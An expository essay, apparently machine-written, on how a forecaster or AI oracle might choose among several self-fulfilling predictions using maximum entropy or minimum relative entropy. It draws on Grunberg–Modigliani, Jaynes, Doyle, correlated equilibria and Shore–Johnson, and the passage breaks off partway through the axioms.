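# Choosing among self-fulfilling predictions by maximum entropy and minimum cross-entropy

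## Predictions that change what they predict

A self-fulfilling prediction is a forecast that is correct once somebody has announced it. Forecasts of elections, prices and bank failures can be self-fulfilling because the people who read them also influence the outcome. There may be only one such forecast, but when there are several, accuracy alone does not determine which one to announce. Two rules for choosing among them draw on information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. Under maximum entropy selection, the forecaster announces the self-fulfilling forecast that leaves the outcome most uncertain. Under minimum cross-entropy selection, the forecaster announces the one that departs least from some earlier prediction.

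For a long time, people worried that there might be no correct forecast at all. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of machine learning research on the subject, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell his argument that a forecast with enough authority and reach sets off economic activity that makes the forecast wrong. If the forecaster tries to allow for this reaction and publishes a corrected figure, people react to that figure too, which makes it wrong as well, and so on without end.

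An election shows both the regress and how to avoid it. Suppose an analyst gives a candidate a 55 percent chance of winning, and some voters like to back a winner. Once they read the forecast, the chance rises to 58 percent. Had the analyst published 58, it would have been 59.2, and had the analyst published 59.2, it would have been 59.7. If p is the announced chance, the resulting chance is 0.36 + 0.4p, so an analyst who knows this can solve p = 0.36 + 0.4p before publishing. The solution is 0.6, which means that if the analyst announces a 60 percent chance, the resulting chance is also 60 percent.

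Political scientists call the pull towards the leader a bandwagon effect, and the opposite pull, sympathy votes for whoever is behind, an underdog effect. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls*, a survey experiment that tested for both, found evidence only of the bandwagon effect. That supports the direction of the reaction in the example but does not establish its strength, which matters a good deal.

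### The reaction function and its fixed points

The rule in the election example is a reaction function f, which maps an announced prediction p to the probability f(p) that the event then has. A fixed point is a self-fulfilling prediction, one with f(p) = p. The baseline is the probability that the event would have if nobody announced a prediction. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made the same distinction in terms of private predictions, which have no influence on events, and public ones, which may. In their terms, the baseline is the correct private prediction and a fixed point is a correct public prediction, and the two can be far apart.

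Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered Morgenstern by proving that correct public predictions exist under mild conditions. They studied the price of a commodity, where suppliers plan according to the price they expect, and a published forecast changes what they expect. Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election forecasts in the same year. Both proofs assume that the outcome stays within bounds and that the reaction to the forecast is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

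For a single probability, Simon's argument can be checked by drawing the graph of f in a unit square, with the announced prediction on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. The two are equal exactly on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph starts at f(0) on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends at f(1) on the right edge, at or below it. If f is continuous, its graph must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and every point where it does is a fixed point.

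Let g(p) = f(p) − p. Then g(0) = f(0), which is at least 0, and g(1) = f(1) − 1, which is at most 0. If f is continuous, so is g, and by the intermediate value theorem g(p) = 0 for some p in [0, 1], so f(p) = p. With more than two outcomes, a prediction is a list of probabilities, and Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a result from topology, guarantees a fixed point when f is continuous.

Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose that any forecast below one half frightens a candidate's supporters into turning out, so that the chance of winning becomes 0.9, while any forecast of one half or more makes them complacent and the chance becomes 0.2. The graph of the resulting chance against the forecast jumps over the diagonal, so no forecast is correct. Correct predictions can also fail to exist in well-behaved markets. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980)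 studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist there unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

The theorem shows that a fixed point exists, but not that a forecaster can reach it by trial and error. The philosopher Roger Buck took it to mean that a forecaster can publish a series of wrong predictions, correcting each for the reaction to the last, and eventually catch up, provided that the sequence converges. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake. It is tempting because the corrections sometimes do converge, as they do to 0.6 in the election example. But suppose there is a strong underdog effect, with a fixed point at 0.5 and a chance that falls by 1.5 points for every point added to the forecast. Corrections would then swing ever more widely around 0.5,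 even though an announcement of 0.5 would still be correct.

A forecaster who knows f can find the correct prediction, but f is hard to know. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, according to Palacio-Vera (2023), *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the forecaster must know every equation of the market and how far suppliers will believe the forecast, since each degree of belief gives a different fixed point. A correct prediction may therefore exist that no forecaster ever learns. Perdomo (2025), *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, provides a method that the 1954 proofs lacked for learning accurate forecasts from data on how people reacted to earlier ones. It works even when reactions are discontinuous, because the forecaster may draw the announcement at random, and accuracy then means agreement with outcomes on average, across a set of tests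 fixed in advance. Perdomo warns, however, that forecasts can pass every such test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, with a squared error as large as that of any rival. A correct forecast can therefore be uninformative, which is a separate problem from having several correct forecasts to choose among.

That question comes up because the theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but allows more. If p and p′ are two different fixed points, then f(p) − f(p′) = p − p′, so the average slope of f between them is 1. A reaction function whose slope is below 1 everywhere therefore has only one fixed point, as in the election example, where the slope is 0.4. If the graph of f crosses the line f(p) = p at several points, rather than only touching it, then there is a range where raising the forecast by one point raises the true value by more than one point.

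Palacio-Vera's distinction between "hermits" and "trackers" helps identify where such stretches are likely. Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded. If hermits dominate, f slopes downwards and can cross the diagonal only once. Trackers do what they expect others to do, and the classic case is depositors who withdraw their money because they think everyone else will. In Palacio-Vera's model, if everybody is a tracker and believes the forecaster completely, every forecast comes true.

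Forecasts may affect election outcomes more strongly than the survey evidence alone suggests, because a small change in vote share can greatly change the chance of winning. Suppose that in a hypothetical even race, a candidate's final vote share has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two percentage points. One extra point of expected vote share would then raise the chance of victory by about 19 percentage points. At that rate, the slope of f would exceed 1 if a bandwagon effect added slightly more than a twentieth of a point of vote share for each point of announced probability.

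### A founder with three correct forecasts

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) provides the example used from here on. A founder asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects how hard everyone works and how much money the startup receives. If the oracle announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the chance of success becomes the number announced, though Heitzig calls 0.8 precarious. The baseline is 0.4.

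Heitzig's reaction function is

f(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36.

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The function rises throughout, from f(0) = 0.05 to f(1) = 0.95, so the startup still has a small chance if the prediction is certain failure, and success is not guaranteed if the prediction is certain success. Announcing the baseline of 0.4 would change the founder's chance to f(0.4), about 0.31, so an outsider who privately estimates 0.4 is right but would be wrong if they published that estimate.

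The slopes of f at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79. To see what they mean, suppose the oracle announces a figure, observes the chance that results, announces that, and carries on in the same way. Let the starting figure miss a fixed point p\* by a small error e. Near p\* the graph of f is almost a straight line, so

f(p\* + e) ≈ p\* + f′(p\*)e,

where f′ is the slope. One round turns an error of e into f′(p\*)e, and n rounds turn it into f′(p\*)ⁿe for as long as it stays small. At 0.1 the error halves with each round. At 0.9 it loses about a fifth. At 0.8 it grows by about a sixth, and goes on growing. An announcement of 0.79 leads to 0.788, then 0.786, then 0.784, and eventually all the way down to 0.1. An announcement of 0.81 leads to 0.812, then 0.813, and eventually up to 0.9.

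A fixed point is stable if repeated re-prediction returns to it after a small error, and unstable if re-prediction moves away from it and does not return. So 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, and 0.8 is the unstable threshold between them. There has to be such a threshold if the graph of f crosses the diagonal three times. The graph starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so the middle crossing goes upwards, and there the graph must be at least as steep as the diagonal. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) has a bank-run example of the same shape. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability of a run, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The slope at 0.6 is about 1.2.

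Instability affects what happens over many rounds, but a single announcement near an unstable fixed point can still be accurate. If the oracle announces 0.79, just below the unstable fixed point at 0.8, the chance comes out at 0.788, a discrepancy of 0.002. If it announces 0.11, which misses the stable fixed point at 0.1 by the same amount, the discrepancy is 0.005. An oracle that speaks only once would therefore be less inaccurate after a small miss at 0.8 than after an equal miss at 0.1.

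The founder's upper two fixed points are fragile in a different way. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the graph of f rises above the diagonal by less than 0.005. If the investors were slightly less enthusiastic, so that every value of f were half a percentage point lower, both upper fixed points would disappear and only the one near 0.1 would remain. An oracle would need a very accurate estimate of f to be sure that more than one prediction would be correct. Heitzig chose the polynomial for its roots, and Oesterheld and colleagues also invented their function, so neither example shows how often real forecasters face several correct answers. The examples are still useful as simple cases for comparing rules.

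### Scores and performative prediction

Much of the recent work on these questions uses the vocabulary of machine learning. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called predictions that influence their own targets "performative". Their opening example is a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Instead of a reaction function, they use a distribution map, which takes a predictive model to the distribution of data that results from using it. Engineers often respond to shifts in this distribution by retraining the model on the new data, which shifts the data again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining would leave it unchanged, because no other model does better on the data that results from using the original.

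Proper scoring rules provide the link with fixed points. A proper scoring rule is a reward for forecasts that is highest in expectation when the forecaster reports its true belief, provided that the report does not affect the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. One example is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability 0.8, its expected score, using natural logarithms, is −0.500 for reporting 0.8, compared with −0.526 for reporting 0.7 and −0.545 for reporting 0.9.

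Write S(p, q) for the expected score of announcing p when the true distribution is q. As Oesterheld and colleagues put it, a prediction p\* is performatively stable if it maximises S(p, f(p\*)) over all p. Here the outcome distribution stays at f(p\*) while p varies, so the proviso about influence holds, and under a strictly proper score the only maximiser is f(p\*) itself. Hence p\* = f(p\*). Every performatively stable prediction is a fixed point, and by the same reasoning every fixed point is performatively stable. (A performatively optimal prediction, the one with the best expected score once its own effect on the outcome counts too, need not be a fixed point.)

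"Stable" has two meanings here. The founder's 0.8 is performatively stable because, if an oracle announced exactly 0.8, the resulting probability would also be 0.8. But it is an unstable fixed point, because any small error grows with re-prediction. From here on, "stable fixed point" means one to which re-prediction returns after a small error.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions on the loss function, retraining converges to a unique performatively stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a single probability and squared error, "weakly enough" means that the slope of f stays below 1 in absolute value. Any function with three separate crossings violates this condition somewhere. The founder's reaction function does so around 0.8, so the theorem does not apply to her case.

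### Entropy and relative entropy

Both selection rules need a way to measure distributions. The entropy of a distribution p over outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

with natural logarithms, and with 0 log 0 counted as 0. It measures how uncertain the distribution is. For an event with two outcomes it is 0 when one of them is certain and reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.693, when both have probability one half. At a success probability of 0.8,

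H = −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ 0.179 + 0.322 ≈ 0.500.

This is the negative of the honest forecaster's expected logarithmic score above, because entropy is the expected logarithmic loss of someone who knows the true distribution and reports it. Entropy doesn't depend on which outcome has which probability, so a 0.1 chance of success and a 0.9 chance have the same entropy, about 0.325.

Relative entropy compares a distribution p with a reference distribution q, usually a prior, meaning a prediction that the forecaster held beforehand:

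D(p||q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

It is 0 when p and q agree and positive otherwise. With the founder's baseline of 0.4 as the prior, the figure for 0.1 is

D = 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) ≈ −0.139 + 0.365 ≈ 0.226.

Relative entropy depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, the relative entropy of 0.8 measured from an even chance is 0.193, but it is 0.223 in the other direction. If the prior q treats all n outcomes as equally likely, D(p||q) equals log n − H(p), so the fixed point closest to the prior is the one with the highest entropy.

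| Fixed point | Slope of f | Under re-prediction | Entropy | Relative entropy to the baseline, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | stable | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | unstable | 0.500 | 0.335 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | stable | 0.325 | 0.551 |

"Minimum cross-entropy" here follows the usage of John Shore and Rodney Johnson, for whom cross-entropy meant relative entropy, D(p||q). In machine learning, cross-entropy is the expected logarithmic loss of a forecast p when the truth is q, −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, which developers train large language models to reduce. Confusing the two would change which prediction is selected. At a fixed point the forecast equals the truth, so the machine learning quantity is the entropy of the forecast. Minimizing it would select the fixed point with the lowest entropy, the opposite of maximum entropy selection, and in the founder's case would leave a tie between 0.1 and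 0.9.

For the founder's question, maximum entropy selection gives 0.8. Minimum cross-entropy selection gives 0.1 if the prior is the baseline, but may give a different answer with another prior. The founder would presumably prefer 0.9. Heitzig would avoid the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. Any of the three numbers would be accurate if the oracle announced it, and its record of accuracy would never show that it could have announced another. This leaves open which number it should announce.

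## The case for the fixed point of maximum entropy

One answer adapts a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed for assigning probabilities when many distributions are consistent with the available facts. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) recommended the distribution with the highest entropy because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Any other choice would be more definite than the facts require. If a forecaster knows only that the prediction must come true, the same reasoning favours the fixed point with the highest entropy, which is 0.8 in the founder's case.

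### A die with a known average

Jaynes illustrated the method with a die. Suppose that over many rolls a die has averaged 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5, and that nobody recorded anything else. The average alone doesn't determine what probability each face should have. A die that lands on 6 seven times in ten and on 1 the rest of the time would average 4.5, and so would a die that lands only on 4 and 5, equally often.

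The maximum entropy distribution is the one that maximises −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ subject to Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ i pᵢ = 4.5. The usual technique for such problems, the method of Lagrange multipliers, adds each constraint to the entropy with an unknown coefficient, here μ and λ. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

−log pᵢ − 1 + μ + λi = 0.

Solving for pᵢ gives an exponential function of i. Since the probabilities must sum to 1,

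pᵢ = exp(λi) / Z, with Z = exp(λ) + exp(2λ) + … + exp(6λ).

An average of 4.5 requires λ ≈ 0.371, so each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the next lower face. The table compares this distribution with two others that have the same average. In the second, the probability rises by equal steps from face to face.

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
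| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 |
| Equal steps | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 1.595 |
| Only 1 and 6 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.611 |

The exponential form holds for any set of known averages, each of which adds a term to the exponent. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, used it to estimate where an impurity atom sits in a crystal. X-ray measurements had shown a moderate preference for certain sites, with the average of a certain cosine equal to 0.3. From this he calculated a probability of 0.48 that the atom would reflect a neutron, just below the 0.50 he would have given without any measurements. If the average had been 0.95, the probability would have been 0.09. The estimate moves further from 0.50 as the evidence gets stronger, as it should if the method adds nothing to the evidence.

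### The counting argument

In 1962 Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes a justification that makes no mention of information or uncertainty. Cut the total probability into a large number N of equal pieces, and throw them at random into six boxes, one for each face of the die. The share of pieces in each box becomes the probability of that face. If the resulting average is not 4.5, empty the boxes and start again. The number of ways to get n₁ pieces in the first box, n₂ in the second and so on is

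W = N! / (n₁! n₂! … n₆!).

All the individual ways are equally likely, so the most probable acceptable result is the one with the largest W. For large N, Stirling's approximation, log N! ≈ N log N − N, gives

(1/N) log W ≈ −Σ (nᵢ/N) log(nᵢ/N).

The right-hand side is the entropy of the shares. The most probable result is therefore, to a close approximation, the maximum entropy distribution.

The effect appears even with small numbers. Oikonomou and Grünwald (2011), in *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, give the example of five balls and three boxes, with no constraint on where the balls go. Of the 3⁵ = 243 ways to place the balls, only 3 put them all in one box, while 150 put at least one in every box.

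Jaynes applied the same count to real rolls instead of imaginary pieces of probability. In M rolls, for large M, a set of frequencies with entropy H can come about in roughly exp(M(H − H′)) times as many ways as a set with entropy H′. For the die, the first two rows of the table look similar, and their entropies differ by less than 0.02. But over 1,000 rolls, the first row's frequencies can come about in tens of millions of times as many ways as the second's. Jaynes's theorem describes the limit as M grows. Oikonomou and Grünwald supplied explicit bounds for finite M and allowed for constraints that hold only approximately.

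Jaynes held that the maximum entropy frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely only if the calculation includes every constraint acting on the die, so a real die may depart from them. If it keeps doing so, some constraint is missing from the calculation, and the discrepancy is a clue to what it is. His example from physics was a method of Josiah Willard Gibbs, which amounts to maximising entropy. By 1900, physicists knew that this method gave wrong values for heat capacities, and that the entropy of real systems was always below the prediction. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, one of the starting points of quantum theory. Jaynes thought the principle most useful when it failed in this way. A forecaster who announces a fixed point cannot learn from such a failure, because the outcome will match whichever fixed point is announced.

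### The smallest worst-case loss

The other main justification treats the choice of a distribution as a game. In *Why maximize entropy?*, Doyle (1982) imagined a game against God, in which God reveals the constraint and the player announces a distribution p. God then picks the real distribution q, which must satisfy the constraint, and a neutral party draws an outcome i from q. The player receives log(pᵢ/μᵢ), where μ is a prior distribution. For the die, if μ gives each face a probability of one sixth, the player gains when p gave the actual outcome more than one sixth and loses when it gave less. Doyle used the logarithm because surprises at independent events should add up.

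Suppose the player announces the maximum entropy distribution for the die. The payment for face i is λi − log Z + log 6, which depends on i only through λi. The expected payment therefore depends on q only through its average. Since God must choose a distribution with an average of 4.5, the expected payment is always the same:

4.5λ − log Z + log 6 ≈ 0.178.

No other announcement guarantees as much. God could always choose the maximum entropy distribution. Because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, the best reply to a known distribution is to announce that distribution, so any other announcement would then earn less than 0.178. The "equal steps" announcement does much worse if God chooses the die that lands only on 1 and 6. The player had thought a 1 very unlikely, but it comes up three times in ten, so the expected result is a loss of 0.150.

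The same result is easier to compare with other work when stated in terms of log loss, the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. Announcing the maximum entropy distribution gives an expected log loss of 1.614, whichever permitted distribution is the true one, and every other announcement has a higher worst-case loss. No permitted distribution q can have an entropy above 1.614, because its entropy is the lowest expected log loss that any announcement can have when q is the true distribution.

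Doyle called the maximum entropy distribution "the least self-fulfilling distribution". He defined the degree to which q verifies p as the player's expected payment, Σ qᵢ log(pᵢ/μᵢ). When q = p, this is the relative entropy D(p||μ), which measures how well p would score if it were true, not whether predicting p would help make it true. A bold distribution scores well if it is true but may score terribly if it isn't. The maximum entropy distribution scores the lowest if it is true, but it scores equally well whatever God chooses.

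Flemming Topsøe had published this connection in 1979. Topsøe (2007), in *Exponential Families and MaxEnt Calculations for Entropy Measures of Statistical Physics*, condenses it into a lemma about a game between Nature and a Physicist. If one of the distributions that Nature may choose has the same expected loss against all of them, then it is both the unique maximum entropy distribution and the Physicist's unique best strategy. Topsøe considers the equilibrium of this game more fundamental to statistical physics than Jaynes's principle. Maximum entropy would then follow from caution about loss, without a separate idea of what it means to be noncommittal.

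Doyle left open which sets of permitted distributions have this property. He doubted that all of them do, and suggested that the set might have to be convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members. The dice that average 4.5 form a convex set, because choosing at random between two such dice also gives an average of 4.5. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that the result holds under very general conditions when the set is closed and convex. They also extend it beyond log loss. For each way of measuring loss, they define an entropy as the lowest expected loss possible when the forecaster knows the distribution. Maximising that entropy leads to the smallest worst-case loss of that kind.

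*The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) generalises the argument further by replacing probability distributions with density matrices, which describe quantum states and can also describe similarities among data points. The von Neumann entropy of such a matrix is the ordinary entropy of its eigenvalues. Wu and Farnia use the result to fill in missing entries of similarity matrices, among other things. Their theorem also assumes that the permitted set is convex. Half a century of extensions has therefore broadened the kinds of object and loss that the argument covers, but has not removed the condition that Doyle suspected.

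The strength of this argument depends on how seriously one takes the worst case. Grünwald and Dawid say they neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, and they warn that minimax methods have problems of their own. A forecaster with good reason to expect some distributions more than others may not care about the one that would cause the largest loss. Grünwald and Dawid also assume that Nature's choice does not depend on the forecaster's, and proper scoring rules need the same assumption.

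### From the die to the founder

Jaynes, Doyle and Topsøe all wrote about quantities that the chosen distribution does not influence. Applying the maximum entropy principle to self-fulfilling predictions extends their reasoning by analogy. Nothing they proved requires this extension, but there are good reasons for it.

Self-consistency is what Jaynes called testable information, the kind to which he restricted the principle. Information is testable if there is a definite procedure for checking whether a proposed distribution agrees with it, and anyone who knows the reaction function can check whether f(p) = p. Jaynes used averages for convenience but did not limit the principle to them. The founder's oracle therefore has testable information that rules out every answer except 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

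Of the three self-fulfilling announcements, 0.9 puts the odds at nine to one in favour of success, 0.1 puts them at nine to one against, and 0.8 puts them at four to one in favour. If the oracle is only required to be correct, it has no reason to prefer the more extreme odds, since 0.8 would be just as correct. Someone who wants the oracle to influence events as little as possible might find this argument more persuasive here than in the case of the die, because the founder's investors would act on the announcement and make the extra certainty real, while a forecaster's overconfidence has no effect on a die.

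This last point can also count against the rule. Jaynes warned against claiming more than the evidence supports, but once the oracle has announced 0.9, the evidence does support 0.9. An announcement at any fixed point is as confident as it should be, so the argument for 0.8 must rest on the principle that an oracle should not create more certainty than accuracy requires, rather than on Jaynes's warning. That principle is about how to act and needs its own defence.

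A less contentious advantage is that the rule is impersonal. Jaynes's basic demand was that two people with the same information assign the same probabilities. Under maximum entropy selection, any two oracles that know the founder's reaction function will give the same answer, provided there is no tie. They don't need to agree on a prior or on whether the startup deserves to succeed, and anyone who knows the fixed points can check that they followed the rule. This matters when the oracle's choice of prediction also determines how much money a company receives.

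The rule selects 0.8 because its entropy is 0.500, while 0.1 and 0.9 each have an entropy of 0.325. Doyle's measure gives the same ranking, since with an even prior a prediction of 0.8 verifies itself to degree 0.193, and the other two to degree 0.368. The entropy that Grünwald and Dawid's method associates with squared error also gives this ranking. For a single probability p it is p(1 − p), which equals 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.09 at 0.1 and 0.9. On any yes-or-no question, both entropies select the fixed point closest to one half.

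Counting also appears to favour 0.8, but the count treats all sequences of successes and failures as equally likely to begin with, and the announcement changes which of them are likely. With ten startups in the founder's position, there are 45 ways for exactly eight to succeed, but only 10 ways for nine to succeed and 10 for just one. With a hundred startups, about 31 million times as many sequences contain 80 successes as contain 90. Even so, if the oracle tells all hundred founders 0.9, about 90 of them will succeed.

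The minimax proof also does not carry over as it stands, because the founder's three fixed points are not a convex set. The midpoint of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, which is not a fixed point because the chance of success would be about 0.42 if the oracle announced it. In the founder's case, the argument for maximum entropy therefore rests mainly on the first and most intuitive of the three arguments, that a forecaster should add nothing to what the constraint requires.

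The 0.8 that maximum entropy selects for the founder is an unstable fixed point. The rule also selects an unstable point in the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, where the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper would announce a 60 percent chance of a run, with an entropy of 0.673, although announcing 10 percent would also be accurate. In both examples the unstable point is closest to one half because it lies between two fairly extreme stable ones. If the fixed points were instead 0.45, 0.8 and 0.9, with 0.8 again unstable, the rule would select the stable point at 0.45.

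Someone who distrusts unstable predictions might remove 0.8 from the founder's list before applying the rule. That leaves 0.1 and 0.9, which have the same entropy, so the rule cannot choose between likely failure and likely success. A small change in f would break the tie: the rule would select the lower fixed point if it moved from 0.1 to 0.11, or the upper one if it moved from 0.9 to 0.89 instead. A difference of one percentage point in the oracle's estimate of a fixed point could therefore decide whether the startup gets its money.

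### Maximum entropy equilibria in game theory

Game theorists have a similar selection problem. An equilibrium of a game is a pattern of behaviour in which no player can gain by changing only their own actions. If everyone expects an equilibrium, they have no reason to act otherwise, so a public prediction of it can come true, as a fixed point can. Many games have several equilibria, and *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria* (Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade, 2007) proposed Jaynes's principle as a guide to choosing among them.

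They applied it to correlated equilibria, a concept Robert Aumann introduced. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and each player does best by following the recommendation as long as the others do. The standard example is a traffic light. The more familiar Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are independent.

Take two drivers who meet on a road in a country with no rule about which side to drive on. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. There are three Nash equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a separate coin. Write P(L, R) for the probability that the signal tells the first driver to keep left and the second to keep right, and similarly for the other combinations. A first driver whom the signal tells to keep left will obey if

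P(L, L) ≥ P(L, R).

The other three conditions have the same form. All four are linear in the probabilities, so any mixture of two distributions that satisfy them also satisfies them. The correlated equilibria therefore form a convex set. Using a coin that both drivers can see to choose between "both left" and "both right" gives another correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the drivers' choices are no longer independent. Like the set of fixed points, the set of Nash equilibria is not convex in general.

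The set of correlated equilibria is convex and entropy is strictly concave, so every game has exactly one correlated equilibrium of maximum entropy. For the two drivers, it gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter, as if each driver tossed a separate coin. They then choose clashing sides half the time, whereas a coin they could both see would prevent every clash. Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum entropy equilibrium can have a lower total payoff than the best correlated equilibrium.

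Ortiz and colleagues still give several reasons for wanting the maximum entropy correlated equilibrium. First, if the others' behaviour stays fixed, no player can make its own actions harder to predict from theirs by switching to a different correlated equilibrium. Second, the equilibrium has a compact exponential form, much like that of the die, with a coefficient for each switch a player might consider from one action to another. A game with 20 players and two actions each has about a million possible combinations of actions, but 40 coefficients are enough to describe its maximum entropy equilibrium. Ortiz and colleagues also provide two algorithms guaranteed to converge to it.

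These reasons don't transfer well to the founder. Card players may want to be unpredictable, but the founder asked the oracle for a prediction because she wanted to know what would happen. And a single probability is already as compact as it can be. Ortiz and colleagues also hoped that maximum entropy might describe where players end up after learning from experience, but in their preliminary experiments a common family of learning rules did not seem to converge to any particular correlated equilibrium, "let alone" the one with maximum entropy.

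A second line of work uses the principle to predict players whose preferences the observer doesn't know. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) start from a record of how people have behaved in a game. They consider every prediction under which the players would have no more regret than they had in the observed behaviour, whatever their preferences. Regret is how much a player could have gained by acting differently. These predictions form a convex set, from which they choose the one with the highest entropy. By Grünwald and Dawid's theorem, this choice has the smallest worst-case log loss. Their longer 2018 version of the paper applies the method to route choice in a simulated road network and to hotel chains' decisions about entering markets in Texas. *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, develops a version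 for games that move through a series of states, with a similar guarantee.

That guarantee is a stronger reason for maximum entropy than concealment or compactness, but it protects an observer who is uncertain about behaviour already taking place. The founder's oracle has no such uncertainty, because it can predict exactly what will follow each announcement. If its goal were a low log loss, it would announce 0.1 or 0.9.

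The work on correlated equilibria does suggest a variant of the rule, in which the oracle draws its announcement at random. Suppose it announces 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 with probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃. Whatever these are, each announcement is correct when the oracle makes it. The possible joint distributions of announcement and outcome form a convex set, just as the correlated equilibria do. The entropy of the joint distribution is the entropy of the random draw plus the average entropy of the fixed points, which is

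−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ + 0.325w₁ + 0.500w₂ + 0.325w₃.

At the maximum, each wᵢ is proportional to the exponential of the corresponding entropy. The oracle would announce 0.8 about 37 percent of the time, and 0.1 and 0.9 about 31 percent of the time each. If only 0.1 and 0.9 were available, it would toss a fair coin, which resolves the tie. But randomizing almost eliminates the preference for 0.8 and makes the founder's prospects depend heavily on chance.

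## The case for the fixed point closest to a prior prediction

Maximum entropy selection ignores how likely the founder was to succeed before she asked. Her baseline is 0.4, but the rule would announce 0.8 even if her baseline were 0.05, as long as the three fixed points stayed the same. Minimum cross-entropy selection uses this information by announcing the fixed point p with the lowest relative entropy D(p||q) to a prior prediction q. Solomon Kullback developed the underlying statistical method in the 1950s to choose a distribution when new information conflicts with an old one.

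### Revising a prior

Suppose a forecaster gives three election candidates, A, B and C, chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and then learns that A's chance is really 0.6. The news does not settle how B and C share the remaining 0.4. Let B's share of it be s. The relative entropy of the new forecast to the old one is

0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5) + 0.4 D(s||0.6),

where D(s||0.6) compares the new split between B and C with the old split of 0.6 to 0.4. Only the last term depends on s, and it is zero when s = 0.6. The revised chances are therefore 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16, and B is still one and a half times as likely to win as C. Maximum entropy makes no use of the old forecast and would give B and C 0.2 each.

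If the news is that some event E has happened, the method agrees with Bayes's rule. Every permitted distribution p then puts all its probability on E, and

D(p||q) = D(p||q_E) − log q(E),

where q_E is the prior conditioned on E. The last term is fixed, so the minimum is at p = q_E. If the forecaster had learned only that C had lost, A and B would move to 0.625 and 0.375. Toda (2011), in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, derives both rules from a modified version of Jaynes's axioms.

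Maximum entropy selection on a yes-or-no question is the same as minimum cross-entropy selection with a prior of one half, because relative entropy to a uniform prior is lowest where entropy is highest. Using maximum entropy therefore still means choosing a prior.

### Shore and Johnson's axioms

Other measures of distance would also keep a revised forecast close to the old one. The best-known argument for relative entropy is by Shore and Johnson, in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, which appeared in its final form in 1980. They held that if there is more than one way to take the same information into account, every way should lead to the same result. They turned this idea into four axioms:

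- Uniqueness: a prior and a constraint determine a single revised distribution.
- Invariance: the result does not depend on the choice of coordinates. A forecaster who describes squares by their sides should agree with one who describes them by their areas.
- System independence: if the prior treats two systems as unrelated and the forecaster learns something about each, revising the two forecasts separately gives the same result as revising one joint forecast.
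- Subset independence: if the outcomes fall into separate groups, such as rainy days and dry days, and the information concerns each group separately, revising the rainy-day forecast alone gives the same result as revising the whole forecast and then looking at the rainy days.

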